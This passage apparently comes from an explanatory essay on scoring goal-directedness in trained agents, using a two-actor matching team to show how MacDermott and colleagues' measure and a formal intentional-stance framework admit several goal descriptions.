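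The score also doesn't show whether the team wants to match or simply prefers A. MacDermott and colleagues warn against using a system's own actions as its goal, because any system that acts predictably can be described as wanting to do whatever it does. An observer could exclude the goal of choosing A for this reason, but that would reflect the observer's choice of which goals to consider rather than a fact learned about the team.

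When an actor that favours A is paired with one that favours B, they rarely match, but the pair's score for matching is again 1.18, because reliable failure scores as high as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases. The pair would then count as strongly directed at avoiding matches, even though training had selected both actors for matching. A selected-effects theorist would say that the actors are failing to perform their function.

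A team like this may have no single correct description. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer can usually interpret the same system as an agent in many ways. The paper also questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. An observer of the original team could say that the pair wants to match, that each actor wants to match, or that each actor prefers A.

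The last two descriptions predict the team's behavior equally well as long as its members stay together. If the actors can learn from earlier rounds, introducing a new partner could make the predictions differ. MacDermott and colleagues' score reflects only the conditions in which the observer measures it, so it can't distinguish the two descriptions until someone tests the team with a new partner.
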